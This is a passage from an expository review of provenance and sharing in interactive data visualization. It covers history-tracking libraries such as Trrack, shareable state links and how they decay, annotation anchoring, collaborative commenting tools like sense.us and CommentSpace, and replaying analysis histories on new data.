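When the analyst picks a new year, the program passes an action to Trrack instead of redrawing the chart directly. Trrack changes the year in the state, adds a node to the history graph and runs the observer for the year, which redraws the chart. If she presses undo, Trrack goes back to the earlier node and runs the same observer. A restored view should match the original because the same code draws both.

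According to Trrack's *The Provenance Tracking Library*, any action developers want to track must be part of the state they pass to the library, so the history omits anything they leave out. If a developer forgets the zoom level, a reader who opens the history will see the chart at its default zoom, with nothing to show that the analyst saw something else.

Each node can also hold the notes, tags and other details described in the previous section. A developer can export the whole graph as a file or connect Trrack to Firebase, Google's online database, which saves each node as it appears. Cutler and colleagues used the library in an online experiment on network diagrams. They kept one history of each participant's progress through the study and another of their steps within each task, so they could open a participant's session and see what was on the screen. But Trrack did not record which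 user contributed which step, so it could not show "who did what when" in a shared session, which the scientists quoted earlier had wanted.

### Trrack's case against SIMProv

SIMProv, the library closest to Trrack, also records histories in web-based charts. Cutler and colleagues classify it as a hybrid that mainly stores actions. They object that jumps between distant states can be slow, and that developers have to write forward and inverse versions of each change, as well as rules for checkpoints. They also object that the exported history refers to things like function names, which mean little outside the original application.

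Camisetty (2017), in *SIMProv*, presents the SIMProv library as easy to integrate. Developers can customise how it captures steps. It keeps the history on the user's machine, with no server, partly for privacy. Several people can explore together in real time, and users can replay past analyses on more recent data. Camisetty, Chandurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Web-based Analytics Applications through Provenance*, call the library a proof of concept. Neither abstract makes a claim about the speed of jumps.

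The complaint about speed is the weakest, since Cutler and colleagues give no timings for either library. Checkpoints also limit the delay, so no jump in the worked example would require more than 39 actions. The complaint about exports matters more for checking, because a reader who has only the exported file can look up the bed cut-off at any step of a Trrack history but couldn't determine it from a list of function names.

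Stored actions do have an advantage for the reuse that Camisetty describes. An action such as "select hospitals with more than 9 patients per nurse" can run again on next year's table. A saved state might list the 28 selected hospitals by name, which doesn't show which hospitals to select from the new data.

Trrack has since moved in this direction. Its second version lets developers mix state-based and action-based tracking, according to an update to the Visualization Design Lab's post. Cutler and colleagues have archived the original code and direct users to the new repository, though developers can still install the old version, according to its documentation. Gadhave reports that Trrack and TrrackVis had been installed more than 12,000 times in total by 2024, which overstates the number of users because one developer may install a library many times. The thesis also names projects that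 rely on Trrack, including the latest version of UpSet, a tool for showing how sets overlap, and reVISit, a framework for running online user studies.

### When the data change

Even a complete history of settings can show a reader something the analyst never saw if the data have since changed. In the Tableau prototype, saved states exclude the database's contents by default, so earlier views change whenever the data do. Users can prevent this by saving an extract of the data, but they must do so in advance.

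Updating the views keeps an analyst's work current but makes it harder for a reviewer to know what she based her conclusion on. SIMProv comes closer to serving both because it records streaming data along with the history, so users can see how an analysis changed as more data arrived.

Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Trrack is not designed to record the history of datasets. If the analyst rescales all the hospital figures to a common range, she creates a new table. The developer can store that table in the node, which makes the history very large, or in a separate file, which leaves a link that may break.

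Even with fixed data, comparing settings doesn't always reveal whether two views were the same. Heer and colleagues note that different filters can produce identical views. For example, if no hospital has between 95 and 99 beds, cut-offs of 95 and 100 give the same dots, but software that compares settings would count two views. They suggest that a history should also index the data in each view if researchers want to know when users returned to something they had already seen.

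### A common format

Histories from different tools would be easier to check if they shared a format. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for describing where things come from. PROV has three basic categories: entities, such as a table or a chart; activities, such as running a filter; and agents, meaning the people, organisations or programs responsible. It also defines the relations between them, so a PROV record of the hospital chart could show that the filtering used the original table and generated the smaller one, that the chart derives from the smaller table, and that the analyst did the filtering.

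Any program that reads PROV could trace the chart back to its sources and find out who was responsible for each step. It couldn't necessarily redraw the chart, because PROV has no standard terms for a bed cut-off, a colour scheme or a selection box. Two visualization tools would have to agree on those terms separately.

Some researchers have built on PROV. *Towards Multi-user Provenance Tracking of Visual Analysis Workflows over Multiple Applications* (Hänel, Khatami and colleagues, 2016) presents a prototype that uses PROV to track the work of several people across several visualization programs. *S-ProvFlow. Storing and Exploring Lineage Data as a Service* extends PROV to record workflows that process streams of data in parallel, and encourages users to add details of their own application, often from standard vocabularies.

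However, PROV does not seem to have become a normal export format for visualization tools. Cutler and colleagues describe Trrack's own format and don't mention PROV, and in 2020 Xu and colleagues still listed provenance standards and integration across tools among the field's needs. Gadhave observes that analysts who switch between tools usually pass on only the data, in a common format such as CSV, and may have to repeat steps in the new tool. If the hospital analyst did this after filtering, her colleague would receive 340 rows and couldn't tell from the file that there were originally 600.

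## Saved and linkable interface states

People usually share an interactive view by copying a link to a single state. Whoever opens the link sees the display much as the sender left it and can continue from there. This makes a link more useful than a picture for checking a published chart, because the reader can change the filters. But the link may stop working or open a different view from the one the sender saw, and the reader can't always tell that the view is different.

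### From settings to a link and back

To make a link, the software first serialises the state, which means it writes the settings as text. For the published hospital chart, the text might be `minBeds=100&year=average&colour=owner`. The software either puts this text in the address, or saves it on a server and puts only a short identifier in the address. When somebody opens the link, the page reads the settings from the address, or uses the identifier to fetch them, and draws the chart.

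Shiny, a toolkit for building interactive data applications in R, can save an interface's state in the web address itself or on the server. *Bookmarking state* (Chang, 2019) shows one address that ends with a setting's readable name and value, and another that ends with a 16-character code, which can be interpreted only with the server's records.

A self-contained address needs no stored record, so nobody has to maintain one. Its main drawback is length. Posit's *Enable bookmarking for a Shiny application*, in the Shiny documentation, warns that some browsers limit addresses to about 2,000 characters. Servers have limits too. The genome browser JBrowse avoids the server's limit by putting the settings in the fragment, the part of the address after a hash sign. JBrowse's *URL query parameter API* explains that browsers never send the fragment to the server, so a long one can't cause the server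 to reject the request.

A self-contained address also exposes its settings to anyone who sees it. If the settings follow a question mark instead of a hash sign, they may end up in the server's logs. This exposure hardly matters for a bed cut-off, but it would matter for a patient's name typed into a search box. Shiny leaves passwords out of its links automatically, but developers have to exclude other inputs themselves. Shiny also leaves uploaded files out of self-contained links, so a link to an analysis of an uploaded table would open without the table.

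A state saved on a server can be much larger, and its address stays short. However, somebody has to keep the files, which Mastering Shiny's *Bookmarking* lists among the main drawbacks. If the operator deletes them, nobody can work out the settings from the code in the address. In Neuroglancer, a viewer for three-dimensional images of brain tissue, the Share button uploads the state to a server, which returns a lookup number, according to a tutorial from MICrONS Explorer. AnnotationFrameworkClient's *JSON Neuroglancer State Service* warns users to be very careful with this number, because they can't easily find the state again without it.

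### A selection of 200 hospitals

Suppose the analyst selects 200 of the 600 hospitals in her table, and each has an 8-character identifier. The identifiers and the 199 commas between them take up 1,799 characters. Many programs write each comma in an address as `%2C`, which raises the total to 2,197 and puts the link over the 2,000-character limit before it records anything else. Real links reach this length. *Deep Dive*, a guide to the brain-mapping software CRANTpy, generates a self-contained Neuroglancer link of 2,053 characters for a set of example neurons.

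If she chose the hospitals by a rule, the link can record the rule instead. `nurse_over=6&return_over=12` selects hospitals with more than 6 patients per nurse and more than 12% of patients returning, and it takes 27 characters. The software could also record a yes or no for each of the 600 hospitals, in table order, which takes 100 characters at six hospitals per character.

| What the link records | Characters | What opens after someone revises the table |
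|---|---|---|
| A list of identifiers | 1,799 to 2,197 | The same 200 hospitals, including any that no longer fit the rule |
| A filter condition | 27 | Whichever hospitals fit the rule now, perhaps 204 |
| A yes or no for each row | 100 | The same rows, which may hold different hospitals |
| The code of a state on a server | 16 | Depends on which of the other three the server stored |

A reviewer can see the selection rule from the condition, but only the list still identifies the original 200 after the figures change. A selection she drew by hand may not match any short condition.

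A link could hold the expected count as well as the condition. With six more characters, `&n=200`, the software could warn the reader if it finds 204 hospitals. This check would miss a revision that removed one hospital and added another. A checksum, a short code computed from the hospitals' identifiers, would almost certainly catch that too.

### The copied address that changes

The UCSC Genome Browser, run by the University of California, Santa Cruz, displays stretches of DNA with rows of data, called tracks, lined up underneath. Biologists often want to send a colleague the view on their screen. In *How to share your UCSC screenthoughts*, Kuhn (2015) tells them not to do this by copying the URL from the address bar, though that is the obvious way.

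The copied address contains the genome version, the position and a code. The code identifies a server record of all the user's other settings, which the server updates as the user works. If the sender turns off a track after sending the link, the colleague who opens it will not see that track. She will still see the right stretch of DNA, because the version and position in the address override the record, so she has little reason to suspect that anything is wrong. Kuhn included such a link in his post as a demonstration, and every reader who opened it could change the tracks that the next reader saw.

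He recommends saving a session, a named snapshot that other people can open and explore without altering it. But the owner can save a new view under the same name, according to the UCSC Genome Browser user guide, and anyone who then reloads the link gets the new view. The session's creation date stays the same, so it doesn't show that the view has changed. This is a serious weakness for links in published papers, because an author could correct a mistake in the view or remove an awkward track after publication without the reader knowing.

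UCSC used to aim to keep sessions for three or four months after somebody last viewed them, and tracks that users had added for as little as 48 hours. It now keeps both until the owner deletes them. Deleting a session breaks every link to it. The results of a sequence search still expire after about 48 hours unless the user converts them into a track. According to the guide, the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* now requires manuscripts to include a private session link so that reviewers can see the data.

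### What a state has to contain

Even a link that nobody has tampered with can open the wrong view if the saved state is incomplete.

| Missing from the state | What can go wrong with the hospital chart |
|---|---|
| Data version | The figures have changed since publication, so some dots have moved and the filter finds different hospitals |
| Software version | A new release reads "100 beds" as "more than 100" instead of "at least 100", and a few hospitals disappear |
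| Default settings | The analyst never changed the colours, so the link omits them; the developers later swap them, and the private hospitals look public |
| Random seed | She drew the hospitals as a network of patient transfers, and the group she circled turns up in another part of the picture |
| Window size | The link stores her selection box as screen positions, which cover different dots in a smaller window |

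The data version is the easiest item to leave out, because the data usually sit outside the interface. In JBrowse's component for circular genome charts, for instance, the link contains only the session. According to JBrowse's *Circular Genome View examples*, the receiving page supplies its own genome and tracks. Two pages with different data could therefore open the same link and show different charts. The UCSC address is better here because it includes the genome version. In brain mapping, even the neuron identifiers change, and the CRANTpy guide converts them to the latest ones before making a link. That keeps the link current, but a reader who wants to see what the analyst saw needs the old version of the map.

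Chang warns that a restored Shiny application may not match the original if it uses random numbers, and recommends fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Programs that lay out networks, for example, often start from random positions, so they need the same seed to produce the same picture. More generally, Chang says that a faithful restore requires the inputs at a given moment to fully determine the outputs at that moment. An application that added a hospital to a list at each click would not meet this condition, because its final inputs don't determine what is on the list. The developer would have to save the list separately.

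Software can solve the window problem more simply by storing the selection box in units of the data, such as 9 to 14 patients per nurse, so that the box covers the same dots at any window size.

### The end of the analysis without the path to it

Even a perfectly restored state shows only where the analyst ended up, so readers learn no more about her latest-year view from a link to the hospital chart than they did from the printed version. Similarly, a link to an attribution graph opens with the groupings its author settled on.

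Writing about web applications in general, Camisetty and colleagues argue that people who work together need to review both the current state and the decisions that led to it. They therefore designed SIMProv to share the steps as well as the state.

Some applications, including Trrack and one of Chang's examples, update the address after every change, but the recipient still gets only the address as it was when the sender copied it.

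A state link lets a sceptical reader run checks that a history might not include, such as switching to the latest year or trying a cut-off of 50 beds. If the clump vanishes, she has found the weakness without any record of the analyst's steps. But she can't learn whether the analyst knew about it, and she has to work out which of the many settings to change.

### How long links last

Studies of ordinary web pages give a rough idea of how long state links might survive. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of sampled pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. In *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), Garg, Alam and colleagues checked 27.3 million addresses that the Internet Archive had first saved between 1996 and 2021, and found that 35.3% still led to a live page in 2023.

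Among addresses that had stopped working, the median lifespan was 1.3 years for pages deep inside a site and 8.8 years for home pages. Most state links resemble the deeper pages. These medians exclude pages that still worked, so they understate how long a typical page lasts. Garg and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and stress that such estimates depend heavily on the sample. Another study put the loss of links from 2013 at 66%, far above Pew's figure.

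These figures miss the most likely way for a state link to mislead readers, which is to open a working page that shows the wrong state. Garg and colleagues counted a page as alive if the server returned it successfully. A server that has lost a saved state but still runs the application may return a working page with the default settings, and an automatic check would count that link as alive. Garg and colleagues also found that a dead address within a site often redirects to the site's home page. A reader sent to the home page of a charting tool at least knows that something is missing, but a reader shown a plausible chart with the wrong filter may not.

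The tools themselves also disappear. *Beyond blast* reports a survey of web-based tools for biologists by Kern and colleagues, which found that about 10% of those published in 2019 and 2020 were unreachable, and that the share rose steadily for older tools. It also cites a 2015 finding that over 60% of the databases in one catalogue had become defunct within 18 years.

A link may depend on several services. fafbseg-py's *Parsing and generating FlyWire URLs* decodes a short link to a map of the fruit fly brain. The link points to a viewer and a separate server that holds the state, and the state points to other locations that hold the images and traced cells. If four such services each had an independent 90% chance of lasting five years, the link would have a 66% chance of lasting that long. Links can also have restricted access. Janelia's *Neuroglancer Short Links* describes links that open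 only for people on the research institute's network, so an outside reviewer could not use them.

Link shorteners add one more service that can fail. In 2024 Google announced that it would switch off all links made with its shortener, goo.gl, in August 2025. Some shared links to Compiler Explorer, a website that shows programmers how compilers translate their code, depended on goo.gl. The site's author copied the links he could find into his own database and asked people to open any old ones they had, so that the addresses would appear in his logs. An August 2025 update to *Google URL Shortener links will no longer be available* (Chandel and Babu, 2024) limits the shutdown to links that showed no activity in late 2024. A link in an old paper with few readers could easily fall into that group.

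The example link in the Trrack paper is fragile for another reason. It opens a specific state of one of Cutler and colleagues' applications, but it points to a numeric server address instead of a domain name. The owner of a domain name can direct it to a new machine, which is much harder to do with a numeric address.

### Archiving pages that fetch their data

Web archives rescue some dead pages. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up the 5.4 million addresses from Pew's study in its Wayback Machine. About 26% of the addresses were dead, including 16% that had copies in the archive and roughly 10% that did not. Among general web pages from 2013, the archive had copies of only about 38% of the dead ones. The Internet Archive counted these copies without checking their contents. It lists heavy use of JavaScript as one obstacle to saving the rest, and most interactive charts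 are on pages that rely heavily on it.

Many such pages arrive nearly empty, and a script then requests the data and builds the page in the reader's browser. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) describes how this leads to incomplete or incorrect replays of archived pages from social media and news sites such as CNN. The archive may have saved the page but not the data that belong with it.

*Adapting the Hypercube Model to Archive Deferred Representations and Their Descendants* (2016) describes two ways an archived page that relies on scripts can fail. A script may request data that the archive never saved, leaving a gap, or it may fetch data from the live web, so that the old page displays new content. An archived hospital chart from 2023 could then show the figures for 2026 under the original caption, which is worse for a reviewer than a blank space. Heritrix, a widely used archiving program,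 did not run scripts at the time, so it missed data that loaded only after a user clicked on something.

Recording what happens inside the browser is more accurate. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) presents WebREC, which stores a page's activity as it runs. In the paper's tests, the number of calls pages made to various browser functions differed from a baseline by an average of 13% when replaying an ordinary archive and 0.7% when replaying a WebREC recording. A page can call different functions and still draw the same picture, so these figures don't measure how many charts would look wrong. WebREC records only what happened during the visit, so it can't show what the hospital chart would have done if someone had moved the bed filter.

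### Making a shared state last

The easiest precaution is to keep each release of the data under its own name and record that name in the state. The hospital link would then open the table as it stood at publication, and the page could offer the newer figures separately.

Authors can also archive a page when they cite it. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) reviews Robust Links, an approach that saves a copy and adds information to the link so that readers can open either the live page or the copy. This protects against both dead links and changes to the content, if the archive can replay the page. For an interactive chart, the author should open the copy to check that it works.

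A persistent identifier, such as the DOI of a journal article, still leads to an item after it moves, as long as the owner updates the registry. The identifier doesn't preserve the item, so the analyst would need to deposit the state, the data and the code in a repository and cite the identifier of that deposit. Kuhn similarly advises biologists who want a permanent link for a publication to keep the session file and their own data on a server they control. He adds in a comment that the session file does not include tracks the user has added, so someone who backs up only that file will lose them.

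The analyst can also save the interactive view as a bundle that works without the original application. *RAIV* (Price, Duggan and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser extension that does this for web-based charts. The user marks the buttons, sliders and other controls to include, and a program then operates each one and takes a screenshot of the result. The bundle consists of a video, with one screenshot per frame, and a file that matches the controls to the frames. When a reader clicks a button, the video jumps to the matching frame, so the chart seems to respond.

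The bundles are small, ranging from 0.3 to 5.2 MB in seven trials. The largest contained 1,203 interactions and took about seven and a half minutes to capture. The bundles contain no data beyond what is visible in the pictures, which helps if the hospital table is confidential. But the extension can't handle some controls, including any that aren't rectangular, and a reader can see only the views that somebody captured. If the analyst captures cut-offs of 50, 100 and 200 beds, the reader can't try 75. Capturing every combination of 20 cut-offs, four years and five colourings would take 400 frames, and adding a choice of ten regions would raise that to 4,000.

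## Annotations attached to a view

A state link takes a second person to the right view, but it doesn't show what to look at or what the analyst concluded. Analysts explain this with annotations, which are the notes, labels, marks and groupings they add to a view or to a step in its history. Whether an annotation stays accurate depends partly on what the software attaches it to, because a note that was correct when written can later appear beside different data.

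### What the annotation layer holds

Chart designers use the term "annotation layer" for everything an author adds on top of the basic drawing. In the hospital chart, the axes and dots are the basic drawing, the circle around the clump is a mark, and the caption is text. The analyst could also label dots with the hospitals' names, save the 28 hospitals as a named group, or link the circle to the latest-year view as evidence against her reading. Researchers who group and name parts of an attribution graph add the same kind of layer.

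Definitions of an annotation differ somewhat. *A Survey on Annotations in Information Visualization* (Rahman, Doppalapudi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 191 papers and excludes axes, legends and tick marks from its definition because a chart needs them anyway. The ten professionals interviewed for *Designing Annotations in Visualization* (Rahman, Lange and colleagues, 2026) defined annotations by function instead, and some of them counted a title as an annotation if it changed how people read the chart. The functional test is more useful to a sceptical reader because it separates a title that only names the variables, such as "Staffing and returns by hospital", from one that makes a claim needing evidence, such as "Thin staffing sends patients back".

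*A Qualitative Analysis of Common Practices in Annotations* (2023) sorts annotations by whether their content comes straight from the data (a hospital's return rate), is derived from the data (23 of the 28 hospitals are private), or is the author's outside knowledge (a chain of private hospitals cut its nursing staff). A reader with the table can confirm the return rate and the count, but can confirm the staff cuts only if the author links to a source.

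Other schemes sort annotations by their target. The 2024 survey by Rahman and colleagues adopts a list of four: data items, positions in the chart's coordinates, parts of the chart such as its title, and earlier annotations. *ChartMark* (2025), a formal language for describing annotations, has the same four. Neither includes saved states. The original list was based on published charts, which usually have only one state, while someone exploring data moves through hundreds.

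### One note under four anchors

Suppose a building has 60 temperature sensors. An analyst plots one dot per sensor, with sensor number on the horizontal axis and the day's average temperature on the vertical axis. Sensors 41 to 45 average more than 40°C, and the rest average between 18 and 24°C. A technician tells her that the five have failed, so she shades the vertical strip that contains their dots and writes "these five points are faulty sensors".

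The next day's table has 12 more sensors, numbered 61 to 72. Technicians have replaced sensors 43 and 44, which now show about 21°C. Somebody has moved sensor 12 above an oven, where it correctly shows 43°C. The table below shows what happens to the note after each change to the original view.

| Anchor | Zoom in on sensors 41 to 60 | Sort from coolest to hottest | Load the next day's data |
|---|---|---|---|
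| Screen position | The strip covers sensors 54 and 55, which work | The strip covers the 16th to 20th hottest sensors, which work | The strip covers sensors 49 to 54, which work |
| Data items: sensors 41 to 45 | The note stays with the five | The note follows the five to the right-hand edge | The note stays with the five, two of which now work |
| Query: above 40°C | The note stays with the five | The note follows the five to the right-hand edge | The note covers 41, 42 and 45, and also 12, which works |
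| Saved state | The note disappears until the reader returns to the original view | The note disappears until the reader returns to the original view | The note is right if the software kept the first day's table |

The screen anchor does worst, and authors end up with it when they export a chart to PowerPoint and annotate it there. *AnnoGram* (Rahman, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues, 2025) reports that many practitioners do this. It proposes extending the languages programmers use to specify charts, so that an author can state what each annotation refers to and let the software place it. An author can still fix a position, in pixels or in the units of the data. A label fixed in data units stays in the right place when the reader zooms, but one fixed at 44°C above sensor 43 would hang in empty space the next day.

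Attaching the note to data items works as long as the items keep their identities. *AnnoGram* lets an author select points by index, so a reordered table could move the note to other sensors. Similarly, if sensor 43 is replaced and the new device keeps its number, the note could end up attached to the wrong device.

One example in *AnnoGram* is a query that highlights all values above a temperature threshold and updates as the data change. This works better for an alarm than for recording a judgement. The analyst called the five sensors faulty because a technician had examined them, and "above 40°C" happened to pick out the same five on the first day. Once the query has run on new data, the note labels sensor 12 as faulty, though nobody has claimed that it is. Rahman and colleagues rated their prototype against eight existing tools and gave it the top mark for portability, meaning how well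 notes adapt to other data and chart types. They did the rating themselves, without users, and it doesn't cover whether an adapted note is still true.

Attaching a note to a saved state best preserves what its author meant, but someone who reaches the same sensors by another route won't see the warning. Some tools combine anchors. *VisPrac*, by Odak, Bhowmick and colleagues, describes a prototype that stores each chart note with its horizontal and vertical position, its chart and one node of the history.

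Storing the state, the five sensor numbers and the rule together would make the note easier to check. When new data arrived, the software could report that two of the five sensors no longer exceed 40°C and that one other sensor now does. The analyst could then renew the note or withdraw it.

### Discussion tied to views in sense.us

Heer, Viégas and Wattenberg built sense.us, a website where people could explore 150 years of United States census data and discuss what they found (*Voyagers and Voyeurs*, 2007). The chart was on the left of the page and the discussion on the right. When somebody commented, the site saved the view with the comment, and clicking the comment later restored that view.

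A reader who arrives at a view on her own also sees any comments that other people have left there, even if she used a different filter to reach it. This works because the site indexes each view by the items visible in it and by display settings such as the scale. In the lab studies, 28.2% of unique visits were to views that people had reached through at least two combinations of settings. Indexing by settings alone would have split the comments on many of those views into separate discussions.

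Commenters can also draw arrows, ovals, freehand lines and text over the chart. A drawing appears only when a reader clicks on its comment. The marks are placed by screen position within a saved state, and Heer and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes a problem when the underlying data change. Users can also collect views in a "bookmark trail", share the trail, or drag views from it into a comment.

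Six members of the research team tried the site first. Then 12 people from the wider lab and 12 at a university each used it for 25 minutes, with a single chart of the workforce by occupation and sex. They had no set task and could see what earlier participants had written. The site also ran for three weeks on IBM's internal network with eight charts. In total, the researchers collected 258 comments and sorted them by content.

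About 81% of the comments contained an observation about the data, 38% a question and 36% a hypothesis. Many of the hypotheses relied on outside knowledge. Participants in both lab studies noticed a drop in the number of bartenders around the 1930s and attributed it to Prohibition. On the IBM site, one user asked why New Hampshire had such high retail sales per person, and another replied that neither New Hampshire nor Delaware, which came second, has a sales tax. About 16% of comments dealt with names, categories or gaps in the data, such as the puzzling occupation "Operative" or the year 1940, which was missing from some views.

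Participants sometimes checked each other's explanations. In an early comment, one participant suggested that fluoridation had caused a fall in dentists' share of the workforce. Another linked to a view showing that dental technicians' share had grown substantially as dentists' share declined, which suggested specialisation within the profession. Neither explanation was proved, but the linked view gave later readers evidence missing from the first comment.

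Exchanges like this were uncommon. There were 195 comments, excluding the pilot, deleted tests and the researchers' own comments. Of these, 140 started new threads and 55 were replies. The longest thread had five comments. Most observations therefore drew no written response, although readers may have checked some without commenting.

Drawings accompanied 68 of the 195 comments, or about 35%, and nearly all the drawings pointed at something in the chart. Participants rated drawings 3.5 out of 5 for making their own comments and 3.2 for understanding other people's, a difference that could easily be chance. Several found that words were enough to identify a peak or a dip. Participants gave reading other people's comments a higher rating, 4.46, for usefulness in exploring the data. The study had no comparison group, so these ratings can't show whether the linked discussion led anyone to better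 conclusions.

### Organising evidence in CommentSpace

Comments are hard to use as evidence if a newcomer has to read all of them. *CommentSpace* (Willett, Heer and colleagues, 2011) added a small amount of structure to the sense.us design. A user can tag a comment as a question, a hypothesis or a to-do, and can link one comment or view to another as evidence for or against it. In the paper's example, an analyst of pop charts suggests that the breakup of a successful group often leads to successful solo careers. A colleague links a view of the hits by former members of the rap group N.W.A. as supporting evidence, and the analyst adds an existing comment about the former Beatles. That comment then appears in both its original thread and the analyst's.

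In the first study, 24 students had 15 minutes to search 181 comments for evidence about a claim that stereotypically male jobs had stayed almost entirely male. Only half of the students saw tags and links. Three of the researchers sorted the same comments without a time limit and found 9 that supported the claim and 24 that contradicted it.

Students with and without tags classified about the same number of comments. But in the draft that Willett and colleagues submitted for review, the median student with tags listed 15 comments as evidence against the claim, compared with 10 for the median student without. Agreement with the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.35 with tags and 0.32 without. Nearly all of this small gain came from the evidence against the claim. For comments that were related but not evidence, students without tags agreed slightly more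 with the researchers. Willett and colleagues claim in the draft's abstract that tags help people classify evidence more accurately, but they changed this in the published abstract to say that tags help people locate evidence more reliably, which fits the results better.

The students then had 20 minutes to add their own evidence. The two groups wrote about equally many comments, but the median number of replies was 7 with tags and 2 without. Tags therefore seem to have encouraged people to build on earlier comments, which rarely happened in sense.us.

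People rarely supplied the tags unprompted, though, probably because those browsing for interest have little reason to label comments for strangers. When Willett and colleagues opened the site to the public for two one-month periods, 32 people left 123 comments but added only five tags and one link.

In a second study, two teams of six spent five days working with data on the costs and returns of American colleges, and only one team had tags. When explicitly asked to organise its comments, that team added 84 tags and 15 links, mostly to comments by other members. Its final reports were about twice as long as the other team's, and three judges, one of them an author of the paper, ranked them higher.

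After dropouts and one exclusion, this comparison was between five people and four. Each condition had only one team, so the difference may reflect the people in each team. The team with tags had also spent a median of 23 minutes going through the comments at the organising stage, compared with 12 for the other team, which had nothing to organise. The extra reading could account for much of the improvement.

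### Presentations that readers can reopen

Tags help people who are willing to work through a discussion, but an outside reader usually wants a short account in a sensible order. Analysts tend to provide one as slides of screenshots, which don't link back to the analysis. *From Visual Exploration to Storytelling and Back Again* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2016) proposes a design called CLUE (Capture, Label, Understand, Explain) that keeps this link.

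CLUE records a history graph as the analyst explores. To make a presentation, she picks states from the graph and arranges them as slides, adding text, arrows and boxes. Each slide points to its state instead of containing a picture of it. The slides can be in any order, because the software finds and carries out the actions that lead from one state to the next. It places the arrows and boxes relative to elements of the chart, such as individual dots, so they stay in roughly the right place on a different screen.

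A reader can step through the slides, stop at any of them and switch to exploring. The reader's new steps form a separate branch of the graph and leave the author's steps intact. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a European historian sends a colleague a presentation on wealth and life expectancy in Europe. The colleague goes back to the point where the historian selected Europe, selects Africa instead and continues from there.

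With the hospital chart, the analyst might show three slides: all the hospitals, the clump, and the clump coloured by owner. The latest-year view would be missing from the slides but would remain in the graph. A reader would have to look for it there, because CLUE hides the graph during a presentation. CLUE also doesn't record edits to the slides, so if the analyst had included the latest-year view in an early version and then removed it, the record would not show the change.

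Gratzl and colleagues demonstrate CLUE with that scenario and with a cancer analysis that some of them had already published. They recreated two of its supplementary figures as an interactive presentation. This shows that the method can handle a real analysis, but the people who recreated the figures knew the original work, and no outside readers tried to check it. The prototype also left out the versions of the data and software.

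### Whether notes steer the reader

A second person who reads the analyst's notes before looking at the data can no longer check the analysis independently. She may see a clump of hospitals because the analyst circled it. Designers generally want annotations to direct attention this way. One professional in the 2026 interviews by Rahman and colleagues said that drawing attention to things that need action made up "a good, strong 80%" of her reasons for annotating.

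Experiments on charts with text support the concern. The 2024 survey by Rahman and colleagues cites studies in which annotations influenced viewers' perceptions and predictions, and describes misleading COVID-19 charts on social media whose annotations attributed changes in the data to unrelated causes. But unlike a reader of a finished chart, a colleague who has the data can test what a note claims.

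CommentSpace's first study is closer to that situation, since only half of the students could see earlier labels. Those who saw them found more evidence against the claim, which moved them towards the researchers' answer. The labels probably helped because they were mostly sensible. Willett and colleagues did not plant wrong labels, so the study can't show how many students would have followed one. They warn that agreement among analysts may be a symptom of groupthink. In their second study, no two people gave the same comment competing tags, which could mean that the tags were right or that nobody wanted to contradict a teammate.

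One modest remedy is to make annotations visually distinct from the chart. The professionals were divided on this. One used bright red arrows so that nobody would mistake her notes for part of the chart, while another styled labels so that "an uninformed viewer might not even realize those labels were added later". The second approach may look better, but readers who can't tell annotations from data don't know which parts of the view to question.

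Hiding the notes at first would do more to keep them from steering the reader's interpretation. Sense.us does this with drawings, though the comments stay in view. A stricter tool could hide the comments too until the reader had written her own interpretation, and then keep both versions in the history. Researchers could use such a tool to measure how much notes steer readers, by showing the notes first to half of the readers and comparing what the two groups wrote.

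But hiding every note would be a mistake. A reader who didn't know that five sensors were faulty might spend an hour explaining a hot spot that didn't exist. Some of the professionals put short caveats directly on their charts because people share screenshots without the text. A sensible rule would be to show warnings about the data from the start and hold back interpretations, though somebody would still have to sort the notes. The hospital analyst's remark that a single year is too noisy is a warning about the data, but it is also her reason for dismissing the view that most weakened her conclusion.

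## Replaying a history and reusing it on new data

A reader can learn an analyst's conclusion from an annotation, but may need to rerun the analyst's steps to check it. A recorded history makes this possible. It also lets people apply the steps to data the analyst never saw, which can reveal more but is easier to get wrong.

### Three operations that people call replay

The simplest operation is reopening a state, as a state link does. This shows the state the analyst reached but not the steps she took to reach it.

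Rerunning the actions on the same data means starting from the full table of 600 hospitals and applying the filter, the selection and the colouring in order. If the result is again 23 private hospitals out of 28, the reader knows that the recorded steps lead to the published chart. Stepping through saved states is a weaker test, because each state loads on its own and the reader would not notice if someone had edited the selection by hand between two recorded steps.

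Rerunning the actions on changed data, such as next year's table, is a stronger test in one respect, because the analyst can't have chosen her 100-bed cut-off to suit figures that didn't exist yet. If the pattern appears again, it is less likely to be the product of trying many views and publishing the best. However, most of the hospitals will be the same, so their peculiarities could produce the pattern again. The test is also fair only if each step still does what she intended, which software can't always check.

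### Twelve hospitals and three newcomers

Selections cause most of the problems in reuse, because a recorded selection has to apply to data its author never saw, and later steps such as filtering and labelling depend on it. Gadhave, Cutler and Lex (2022), in *Reusing Interactive Analysis Workflows*, distinguish between storing a selection as a list of the selected items, a range on each axis, and a pattern such as "this cluster".

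Suppose the analyst draws a box around a tight clump of 12 hospitals, with 9 to 11 patients per nurse and 18% to 21% of patients returning. Nine of the 12 are private. The next release of the table leaves their data unchanged and adds three public hospitals that anyone looking at the chart would count as part of the clump. Two of the new hospitals fall inside her box. The third, with 11.2 patients per nurse, falls just outside it.

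| What the history stores | What a rerun selects | Private hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| A list of 12 identifiers | The original 12 | 9 of 12, or 75% |
| The edges of the box | The original 12 and two newcomers | 9 of 14, or 64% |
| The cluster | All 15, if the algorithm finds the same clump | 9 of 15, or 60% |

All three reruns finish without an error, and a reader who saw only one of them would have no reason to doubt it.

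Gadhave and colleagues consider lists the least useful for new data, because a list leaves out new items even when they clearly belong. Ranges pick up new items inside the box but lose items that move out. If staffing worsened everywhere and the whole clump shifted right, the box would miss much of it, while a cluster selection could move with it. But this ranking assumes that the analyst cares about a kind of hospital. If she had visited those 12 hospitals and wanted to follow them over time, the list would be the right choice, and the other two methods would add hospitals she had never visited.

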